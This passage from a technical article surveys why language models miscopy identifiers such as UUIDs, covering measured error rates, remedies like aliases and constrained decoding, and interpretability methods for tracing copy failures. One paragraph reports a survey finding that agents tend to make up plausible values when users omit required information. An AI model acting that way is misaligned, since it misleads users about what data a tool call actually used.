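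With 100 items in 50 classes, all three versions made only two to four errors. A constant error rate per UUID would have produced about 24, half as many as before. As with the lists of decimals, the output length could explain the sudden increase, because an answer that ended too early would be missing many IDs, but Hale doesn't report the output limit. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, was also more accurate with integers (100 per cent) than with UUIDs (80 per cent).

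Anthropic reports in its tool-writing guide that replacing UUIDs with meaningful names, or with sequential numbers starting at zero, significantly improves Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, but it gives no figures.

### Copy errors in tool calls

A wrong identifier in an agent's tool call may be made up rather than miscopied. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of agent failures, describes an experiment in which models tended to make up a plausible value when users left out required information.

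The software between the model and the tool can also change a correct call. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12.0 per cent of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7 per cent of cases. Someone reading only the agents' transcripts would have blamed the model for 95.1 per cent of the failures, although the software caused more than half. To identify a copy error, a developer therefore has to compare the source with the string the model wrote, before any other program processes it.

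There seem to be no peer-reviewed measurements of agents miscopying random identifiers, but a few studies measure similar errors. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Hoang gave an AI travel agent a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it. Over 200 trials, 11 to 13 per cent of the cells had errors in the formats where the model rewrote the data. The errors included wrong times, missing rows and abbreviated names, though the abbreviations may be harmless to a traveller. Some of the longest lists ended early without warning.

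Models make fewer errors when the strings to copy are meaningful names. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, counted calls to tools that didn't exist. They found none in 2,599 calls by five versions of Claude, which puts the true rate below about 0.12 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the Qwen3 family, the rate peaked at 1.87 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model and was zero in the largest. Tool names consist of familiar words, so these rates are weak evidence of how accurately models copy UUIDs.

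Wrong parameter values can do more damage than choosing the wrong tool. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), parameter errors usually lowered task success by over 12 per cent, while choosing the wrong tool lowered it by less than 8. Agents often detected a wrong tool choice and tried another tool, but they tended to continue with a wrong parameter. Larger models were hardly better at recovering from wrong parameter values.

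### Letting a program do the copying

In the replacement that Hale tested, a program collects the UUIDs from the input, assigns each distinct one a number, puts the numbers in the prompt in place of the UUIDs, runs the model and converts the numbers in its answer back to UUIDs. The model writes one token per UUID instead of about 24. If it returns the right number, the program restores the exact UUID.

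Short aliases reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect. If 100 records are numbered 0 to 99, every wrong number in that range belongs to a real record, whereas a miscopied UUID almost never does. Spreading the aliases over a larger range helps. If the program picks 100 of the 1,000 three-digit strings at random, only about 10 per cent of the wrong strings belong to a record, and each alias is still a single token in tokenizers that group digits in threes.

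*The Account Number Your LLM Could Not Actually Copy* recommends aliases such as A1 and B7, which look different from ordinary numbers. If the aliases were plain numbers, a program restoring the original UUIDs in free text might replace the 12 in "12 items" with a UUID. The blog post also suggests keeping one table of aliases for the whole session, because if the program renumbered the records after each message, an earlier alias could point to a different record.

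A second remedy leaves the identifiers unchanged but restricts the output to those on a list. Before each step, a program finds the tokens that could continue at least one valid identifier and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity. If the list has 1,000 random UUIDs, usually only one candidate is left after five hexadecimal digits, and the program forces the remaining digits. The model therefore only has to choose among 1,000 records, which takes about 10 bits, instead of copying the 122 random bits of a UUID.

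But if the model's first digit is wrong, the program still completes a real but incorrect UUID. Without the restriction, the model might have written a nonexistent UUID, which a lookup would reject, so the restriction can make a detectable error undetectable. Providers also offer a weaker form that enforces only the format of a tool call, so a call can still contain the wrong account number. Ronacher, a programmer, investigated a session in which Claude Opus 4.8 produced malformed calls about 20 per cent of the time, and found that turning on strict tool invocation eliminated them in his runs.

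A third remedy is to have the model write code that copies the data. When the model writes order["id"], the computer copies the exact characters, so the model doesn't have to reproduce them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes this for agents connected to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. It warns that models may make mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data between tool calls. It proposes that the model instead write a program that passes data from one tool to the next, so the data need not enter the prompt. The software can also show the model placeholders for email addresses and phone numbers and restore the real values in the next call. The method requires a secure environment for running the model's code.

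Hoang tested a related method that sends the tool's data directly to the user interface, alongside the model's text. All the fields arrived correctly, as the method guarantees, and the response was 3.8 times faster than when the model rewrote the data in Markdown. Haque and colleagues recommend that the model write code to load long lists of constants from a file. If the values have to be in the code, a program should count them and compare a checksum of the whole list with one computed from the source. An order-dependent checksum would also detect the rearranged lists that Haque and colleagues' validator accepted.

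### Copy heads and corrected margins

Developers can also try to make the model itself copy better. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output to the usual one, which scores every token in the vocabulary. This copy head scores earlier positions in the text instead. It gives each earlier position j a weight as an attention head would, using a query q and a key kⱼ:

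aⱼ = softmaxⱼ(kⱼ · q / √D),

where D is the length of the vectors. It then adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token to get that token's copy probability. If two positions hold a 5 and have weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the copy probability of 5 is 0.7.

The final probability of a token v is a mixture of the two outputs:

p(v) = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary(v) + λ p_copy(v), with λ = c(1 − s).

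Here c is the probability that the ordinary output assigns to a special copy signal. The copy head can also put part of its weight, s, on a "nothing to copy" option, and that share goes back to the ordinary output. Normal next-token training teaches the model when to copy, without any examples labelled as copies.

Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy head, on up to 200 billion tokens of educational web text. To test copying, they repeated a sequence of random tokens and measured how well the 1.7-billion-parameter models predicted the second half. The models with a copy head were almost perfect at every length when they used full attention or a mixture of full and local attention. The ordinary models got worse as the sequences grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, well within the training length, the ordinary full-attention model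 had an average loss of 13.8. This is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability, so it must often have given high probability to wrong tokens.

These base models are small and were trained only on web text, so their failure doesn't imply that commercial models fail on random strings. The test also used tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, so few would repeat within a sequence. It measured average prediction loss when the preceding tokens were correct, not whether the models copied identifiers exactly.

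Models with a copy head developed fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if it gave the right source token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In sequences of 128 tokens, they found 4 such heads in models with a copy head and 13 to 15 in ordinary models. They conclude that the copy head takes over work that ordinary models spread across many heads. This is plausible, but the comparison measured attention patterns and didn't involve disabling any heads.

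They also hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the training length. The table gives scores averaged over all lengths and positions.

| Attention | Ordinary model | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Mostly local, some full layers | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| Local only, last 256 tokens | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The model with only local attention improved the most, because its copy head could attend to text that was out of range for its other layers. The prompt contained only one number, so the test didn't include similar numbers that the model might confuse.

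The copy head seems to help mostly by improving training. In an ordinary model, the error signal from tens of thousands of vocabulary entries passes through a much shorter vector, which loses over 99 per cent of it (measured by the size of the gradient). The copy head provides a second path that loses less. When Godey and Artzi stopped its signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The copy head also didn't improve models that read single bytes, which have a vocabulary smaller than this vector. Adding a copy head to an already trained model may therefore help much less than training with one from the start.

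Zhang and colleagues' method, CopyGen, works with models that have already been trained. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the output that also appears in the source. If the match is long enough and passes a check by a small trained network, CopyGen proposes several more tokens from the source. The original model scores each one, and a second small network adjusts the logit margin up or down by a limited amount. CopyGen accepts tokens until one falls below a threshold. On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, it raised exact-match accuracy by an average of about 35 per cent in relative terms (a rise from 40 to 54 per cent, for example, would be a 35 per cent gain). It still relies on matching recent text, so when several places match, the longest acceptable continuation may belong to the wrong record.

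### Why a valid identifier can still be the wrong one

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short aliases | exact restoration of the identifier | the model picks the wrong alias |
| Output restricted to a list | an identifier from the list | the model picks the wrong entry |
| Checksum in the identifier | rejection of almost all damaged strings | an intact identifier from another record passes |
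| Lookup | the record exists | it may be the wrong record |
| Copying by code | exact transfer of the data | the code reads the wrong field or row |
| Copy head or corrected margins | nothing, but accuracy may rise | any of the copy errors above |

None of these remedies can establish that the identifier belongs to the record the user meant, because a nearly identical identifier for another record is just as valid. The information needed to tell them apart is in the request and the surrounding text.

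*Oilbird* (2026), a paper on speculative decoding, includes a conversation that illustrates the problem. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens for the main model to check. One call in the conversation requested the travel status of someone called John, and the next concerned another person. Both calls began with the same words, so a drafting method that matched the preceding text continued the second with "John". The name was valid and had worked a few lines earlier. The main model can reject such a draft, but an induction head in the main model could make the same match.

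Looking up a copied identifier catches fewer errors in short numbers than in UUIDs, because a larger share of the possible short numbers is in use. If a bank has issued a million eight-digit account numbers at random, about one wrong number in a hundred belongs to another customer. With consecutive invoice numbers, changing the last digit nearly always gives another real invoice.

A program can catch more copy errors by checking the identifier against other data it has. If a customer has logged in, the program can reject any order number that belongs to someone else. It can also require the model to give the customer's name with the number, then compare both with the database. This catches a name and number copied from different records, but not a pair copied from the same wrong record. To catch that error, the program needs a name from a separate source, such as the customer's account or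 a confirmation by the user.

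## Making rare copy errors frequent enough to study

To find out why a model miscopies identifiers, a researcher needs examples of the errors. Good models make so few errors on ordinary strings that waiting for them to occur is slow and expensive.

### How many copies a test needs

If a model miscopies one identifier in 10,000, a researcher needs about a million copies to collect 100 failures. Even then, the researcher can estimate the error rate only to within about 20 per cent and will have few examples of each kind of failure.

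A small test of such a model will nearly always produce a perfect score. With 50 copies, the chance of seeing any failure is 0.5 per cent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n copies is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly

p = 3 / n.

Fifty perfect copies are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 perfect copies.

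The 500 research-paper passages that Veitsman and colleagues used to check their prompts produced no errors, which puts the failure rate below about 0.6 per cent of passages. At about 500 tokens per passage, the error rate per token was probably below one in 83,000, if errors at different tokens are independent. Wen and colleagues used 50 strings per length range in their binary tests. This was enough to show that the models often failed, but with that many strings, a measured accuracy of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

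Comparing two conditions takes even more copies. A researcher needs about 235,000 copies under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a change doubles the failure rate from one to two in 10,000. If the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, about 200 copies under each condition are enough. The copies should use different strings, since repeating a prompt under greedy decoding adds no information.

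With an open model, much of this work doesn't require generating any copies. The researcher puts the source and its correct copy in one prompt, and a single pass gives the model's probabilities at every step, as in Speicher and colleagues' per-token measure. Greedy decoding would produce an exact copy if the correct token has the highest score at every step. For sampled decoding, the chance of a failure is one minus the product of the correct tokens' probabilities. If a UUID has 28 tokens, 27 of them with a probability of 0.9999 and one with 0.98, that chance is 2.3 per cent. Drawing samples would take thousands of copies to measure this accurately. (The method counts a copy as wrong if the model would write the right characters with different tokens, so the researcher should generate the apparent failures in full.)

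### Ways to cause more errors

Each of the following changes should raise the error rate while leaving the basic instruction, to copy the string, the same.

| Change | What it makes harder | Other effects to control for |
|---|---|---|
| Longer strings | keeping count, and focusing attention among more positions | more steps at which to fail, output limits |
| Smaller alphabet | matching recent tokens | less information per token, merged tokens |
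| Planted repeat | matching recent tokens at one chosen place | the string looks less random |
| Near twin | choosing between two similar sources | a longer prompt |
| More text between source and copy | attending over a distance | more positions in total |
| Different token boundaries | working out which digits a token contains | unfamiliar input |
| Lower numerical precision | telling nearly equal scores apart | small errors throughout the model |

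String length is the easiest factor to change, but its effect is the hardest to interpret because longer copies fail more often even when the error rate per token is constant. Researchers should divide the number of first errors by the number of tokens the model had a chance to copy. If this rate stays constant as strings grow, longer strings fail more often only because they contain more tokens to get wrong.

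A smaller alphabet affects context-based copying much more directly, because the last few copied tokens match many more places by chance.

Planting repeats gives researchers the most control, because they know in advance where the error should occur and which wrong token the model should write. Lengthening the repeated fragment shows how far back the model can match. Jelassi and colleagues used this method to find a limit of about five letters in a small transformer. The random flips in Wen and colleagues' test are a less precise version of the same method. With blocks of ten letters, flipping 2 per cent of the letters leaves about 82 per cent of blocks intact, and flipping 30 per cent leaves about 3 per cent intact.

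A near twin needs to differ from the identifier to be copied both before and after the fragment they share. The earlier difference gives the model the information to tell them apart. Without the later difference, a model that switched to the twin would still write the correct characters, and nobody would notice the switch.

A researcher can study the effect of distance by placing the same filler text either between the source and the copy or before the source. The two prompts then have the same length but differ in how far the source is from the copy. The "ignore" instructions in Liu and colleagues' flip-flop task served as such filler.

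One way to change token boundaries is to ask for the number in a different format, but the model must then regroup the digits as well as copy them. Another is to split the same input characters into unusual tokens, which leaves the requested string unchanged. *Broken Tokens?* used the second method on ordinary benchmarks.

Lower precision is the least specific of these changes because it affects every calculation. In bf16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits of about 20 that differ by 0.05 may round to the same value. Rounding only the logits should change only choices with tiny margins. If lower precision elsewhere in the model changes choices where the top token's logit led by 9, it has damaged an earlier step in the calculation. Veitsman and colleagues ran their prompting experiments at full precision, without quantization (storing a model's weights with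 fewer bits), so heavy rounding is an unlikely cause of the errors they found.

### Finding the first wrong token

Suppose the source has one token per digit and contains the fragment 3 5 8 twice:

7 3 5 8 1 6 0 3 5 8 9 2

The model writes

7 3 5 8 1 6 0 3 5 8 1 6 0 3 5 8 9 2.

After the second 3 5 8, the model wrote the 1 that follows the first 3 5 8. It kept copying from there until it reached the second 3 5 8 again, and this time it continued correctly.

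Veitsman and colleagues align each output with its source using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, designed to compare protein sequences. It rewards matching tokens, penalises mismatches and gaps, and finds the alignment with the best total score. In the mock-Latin example, where the model repeated a closing phrase, the algorithm matched the first 14 tokens shown and grouped the next 14 into a single insertion.

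In the digit example, the alignment algorithm finds an insertion of six digits but can't determine where it starts. Removing 1 6 0 3 5 8 after the tenth digit restores the source, and so does removing 3 5 8 1 6 0 after the seventh. Repeated fragments make such ties common. Alignment is therefore useful for classifying an error, but comparing the two strings from left to right is a better way to find the first wrong token. Here the strings agree for ten digits, and the eleventh is a 1 in the copy and a 9 in the source. The comparison should use characters rather than tokens.

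The researcher should then discard the later errors. Once the model has written the wrong 1, it accurately copies the next five digits from the wrong place, so all six extra digits come from one bad choice. To test the remaining steps, the researcher can supply the correct 9 and let the model continue.

At the first error, the researcher gives the model the source and the ten correct digits, then records how far the logit of the correct next digit, 9, is above or below that of its strongest rival, which should be the 1. This margin is negative if the error occurred under greedy decoding, but it can be positive under sampling, because a rival that trails by 4 is still drawn about 1.8 per cent of the time when there are only two candidates. The researcher can therefore use the margin to tell whether the model retrieved the wrong token or retrieved the right one but sampled another.

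Margins also show an effect before any copy fails. If their standard deviation across strings is 3, about 140 strings per condition are enough to detect an average drop of 1.

The margin needs a comparison, which a matched string provides:

7 3 5 **4** 1 6 0 3 5 8 9 2

The comparison string differs from the failing string only in its first 8, which is replaced by a 4 so that the fragment 3 5 8 occurs once. If the model copies the comparison string correctly, the difference between the two strings' margins at the 9 measures how much the repeat reduces the margin. A strong model would copy both of these short strings correctly, so a real test would need a longer repeated fragment.

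### Patching a successful copy into a failed one

Activation patching tests which parts of the model cause the difference. An activation is an intermediate result in the network, such as the output of one attention head at one position. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The first run processes the clean prompt, here the matched string, and saves the activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt, here the string with the repeat. The third processes the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation with its saved value from the first run.

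In all three runs the researcher supplies the correct copy up to the tenth digit and measures the difference D between the logits of 9 and 1. The share of the margin that the patch restores is

(D_patched − D_failed) / (D_successful − D_failed).

If D is 9 in the successful run, −1 in the failed run and 6 after the patch, the patch has restored 0.7 of the difference.

The following design is a proposal. It predicts what should happen if the model copies by matching the last token.

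| Activation taken from the successful run | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head's output at the 1 in the source | partial recovery |
| The same output at the 1 in the source and the 1 in the copy | nearly full recovery |
| Previous-token head's output at the 9 in the source | none |
| Induction head's output at the last copied 8 | large recovery |
| Output of an unrelated head | none |

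In the failed run, three positions store 8 as their predecessor: the 9 and the 1 in the source, and the 1 already written in the copy. If their scores are equal, the 9 gets a third of the attention. Patching the source's 1 changes its stored predecessor from 8 to 4, which raises the 9's share to a half. Patching both 1s leaves the 9 as the only match. The 9 has the same predecessor in both strings, so patching it provides a control.

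The design also distinguishes ordinary induction heads from the position-shifting mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. That mechanism doesn't use stored predecessors, so patching the 1s should have little effect on it.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, shows which activations are necessary for a correct copy, whereas restoring a failed run shows which are sufficient (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If two heads must both work, restoring either alone may do nothing, but breaking either causes a failure. If either head is enough, restoring one fixes the copy, but breaking one may do nothing. Copying probably involves both arrangements, because induction heads depend on previous-token heads but can replace one another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate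 for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution, so breaking an important head may show less than a third of its real effect.

### What a patch can miss or get wrong

Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The failing and matched strings have the same length, and the 9 is in the same position in both. A head that tracks position would therefore look irrelevant, even if it prevents copy errors on other strings. Finding such heads requires pairs of prompts that differ in position but contain the same repeat.

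Replacing one digit with another is a better way to create the pair than adding random noise to the digit's representation. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, and in plots of each layer's importance, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. In another task, noise made a normally helpful attention head appear harmful. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes, though they call their evidence tentative.

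Even well-chosen pairs can miss relevant heads. Earlier researchers had mapped a GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. In that circuit, swapping tokens and measuring logit differences identified only one of two induction heads.

The logit difference can also produce false positives. In the failed run, the model gives 1 a higher logit than 9, so a patch that damages the model and makes all digits equally likely raises D from −1 to 0. In the example above, this counts as a restoration of 0.1, although the model still isn't copying the 9. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each logit separately, which would show whether the logit for 9 rose or the logit for 1 fell.

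More seriously, a patch may restore the right answer through a part of the network that never contributes to normal copies. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. In four open models, including Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, they planted hidden pathways that did nothing on any ordinary test prompt. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only by activating these pathways. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural counterpart did not reliably identify these cases, and did worse than chance on one of the two tasks.

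Their alternative limits each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but not reliably when only the combination of values was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. About 30 per cent did in one subject–verb agreement test on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but that test used an optimised search that excluded the main known mechanism. Simply exchanging a head's output is probably less risky, although none of these tasks involved copying.

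Testing every component separately takes one run per component for each prompt pair, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, so testing 1,024 heads on a thousand pairs would take about a million runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes.

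*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats the reliability of this estimate as an open problem because networks are not linear. The estimate should be especially poor when positions tie for attention. If two positions share the attention equally and a patch lowers the rival's score by 10, the correct position's true weight rises to nearly 1, but the linear estimate is 3. The method can produce a shortlist of heads, but the researcher then has to run the actual patch on each one.

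### Why a head attends to the wrong place

Patching can identify the head that attends to the 1, but it doesn't directly show what in the model's representation attracted it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores into smaller parts. They first describe each position's activation as a sum of features, which are learned patterns that researchers label by the text that triggers them. If the query position has features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the key position has features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, the attention score is

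s = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ),

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features leave out. W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally" when the text has already named Aunt Sally. The heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the features for aunts' and uncles' names from the key at "Sally" in between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found that a feature for "Mary" in the query interacted with one for "token after Mary" in the key, which is much like the stored predecessor in the basic account of induction heads.

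For a copy error, the useful quantity is the difference between the attention scores of the correct position and the rival. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes, a raw score alone doesn't show which key wins. Both scores use the same query, so anything the two keys have in common cancels out. If both keys encode "token after 8", that feature doesn't affect the difference, and the remaining terms should show whether an earlier token, the position or something else favoured the wrong key.

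Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain competition between positions, and they leave positional effects to future work. Competition and positional effects both matter for repeated fragments. Related methods look for a few directions in the query and key vectors that account for attention. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies signals that one part of a model writes into a token and an attention head later reads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds directions for categories of meaning and for binding, which means associating items that belong together. Binding could be relevant to near twins, where a model has to keep each identifier attached to its own record.

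### Do induced errors have the same cause as natural ones?

Losing count in a row of 3,000 identical letters and changing a digit in a UUID may have unrelated causes. The UUID error could come from a similar familiar string, a random draw or rounding. Planting a repeated string would make context matching fail more often whether or not context matching causes any natural errors. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from stress tests alone, and answering it requires at least some natural failures. The tests below are proposals.

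One way to test an explanation for copy errors is to check whether the induced error rate predicts the natural one. Suppose 5 per cent of copies fail when a hash is altered so that the same five-digit sequence appears twice. About one SHA-256 hash in 600 contains such a repeat by chance, so these repeats should cause errors in about one ordinary hash in 12,000. A natural failure rate close to this would fit the explanation. If the model miscopied one hash in 1,000, such repeats would account for less than a tenth of its errors.

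The wrong tokens provide further evidence, because a context-matching error should produce a token that follows a similar fragment elsewhere in the prompt. With only 16 hexadecimal digits, some wrong tokens will fit this pattern by chance, so the researcher has to compare the share that fit with the share among randomly chosen wrong digits.

A third test uses the heads that patching identifies in induced failures. Patching in activations from those heads should also correct natural failures, and disabling the heads should lower margins on ordinary strings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a similar standard for any proposed circuit, in which patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, and the effect transfers to held-out examples. Natural failures are the best examples to hold out. If one copy in 10,000 fails, finding 20 failures takes about 200,000 copies, which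 is practical with a small open model because checking each string takes a single pass.

Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction circuit only on strings without repeats, so they didn't test which heads caused the failed copies of longer texts.

Margins can also help predict where natural errors will occur. Testing this with a single prompt would be circular, because under greedy decoding the margin at a wrong token is negative by definition. Measuring margins with one wording of the prompt and looking for errors with another avoids the problem. If errors concentrate at tokens that had low but positive margins under the first wording, those errors probably belong to the same range of difficulty as ordinary copying.

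The overall distribution of margins provides a rougher check. If margins were normally distributed with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, about 3 tokens in 100,000 would fall below zero, and a 35-token hash would fail about once in 900 copies. Real margins may not follow this distribution, especially at the extremes. But if errors were far more common than the measured margins suggest, and occurred at tokens where the model usually had a large lead, they would probably have a separate cause that the stress tests missed.
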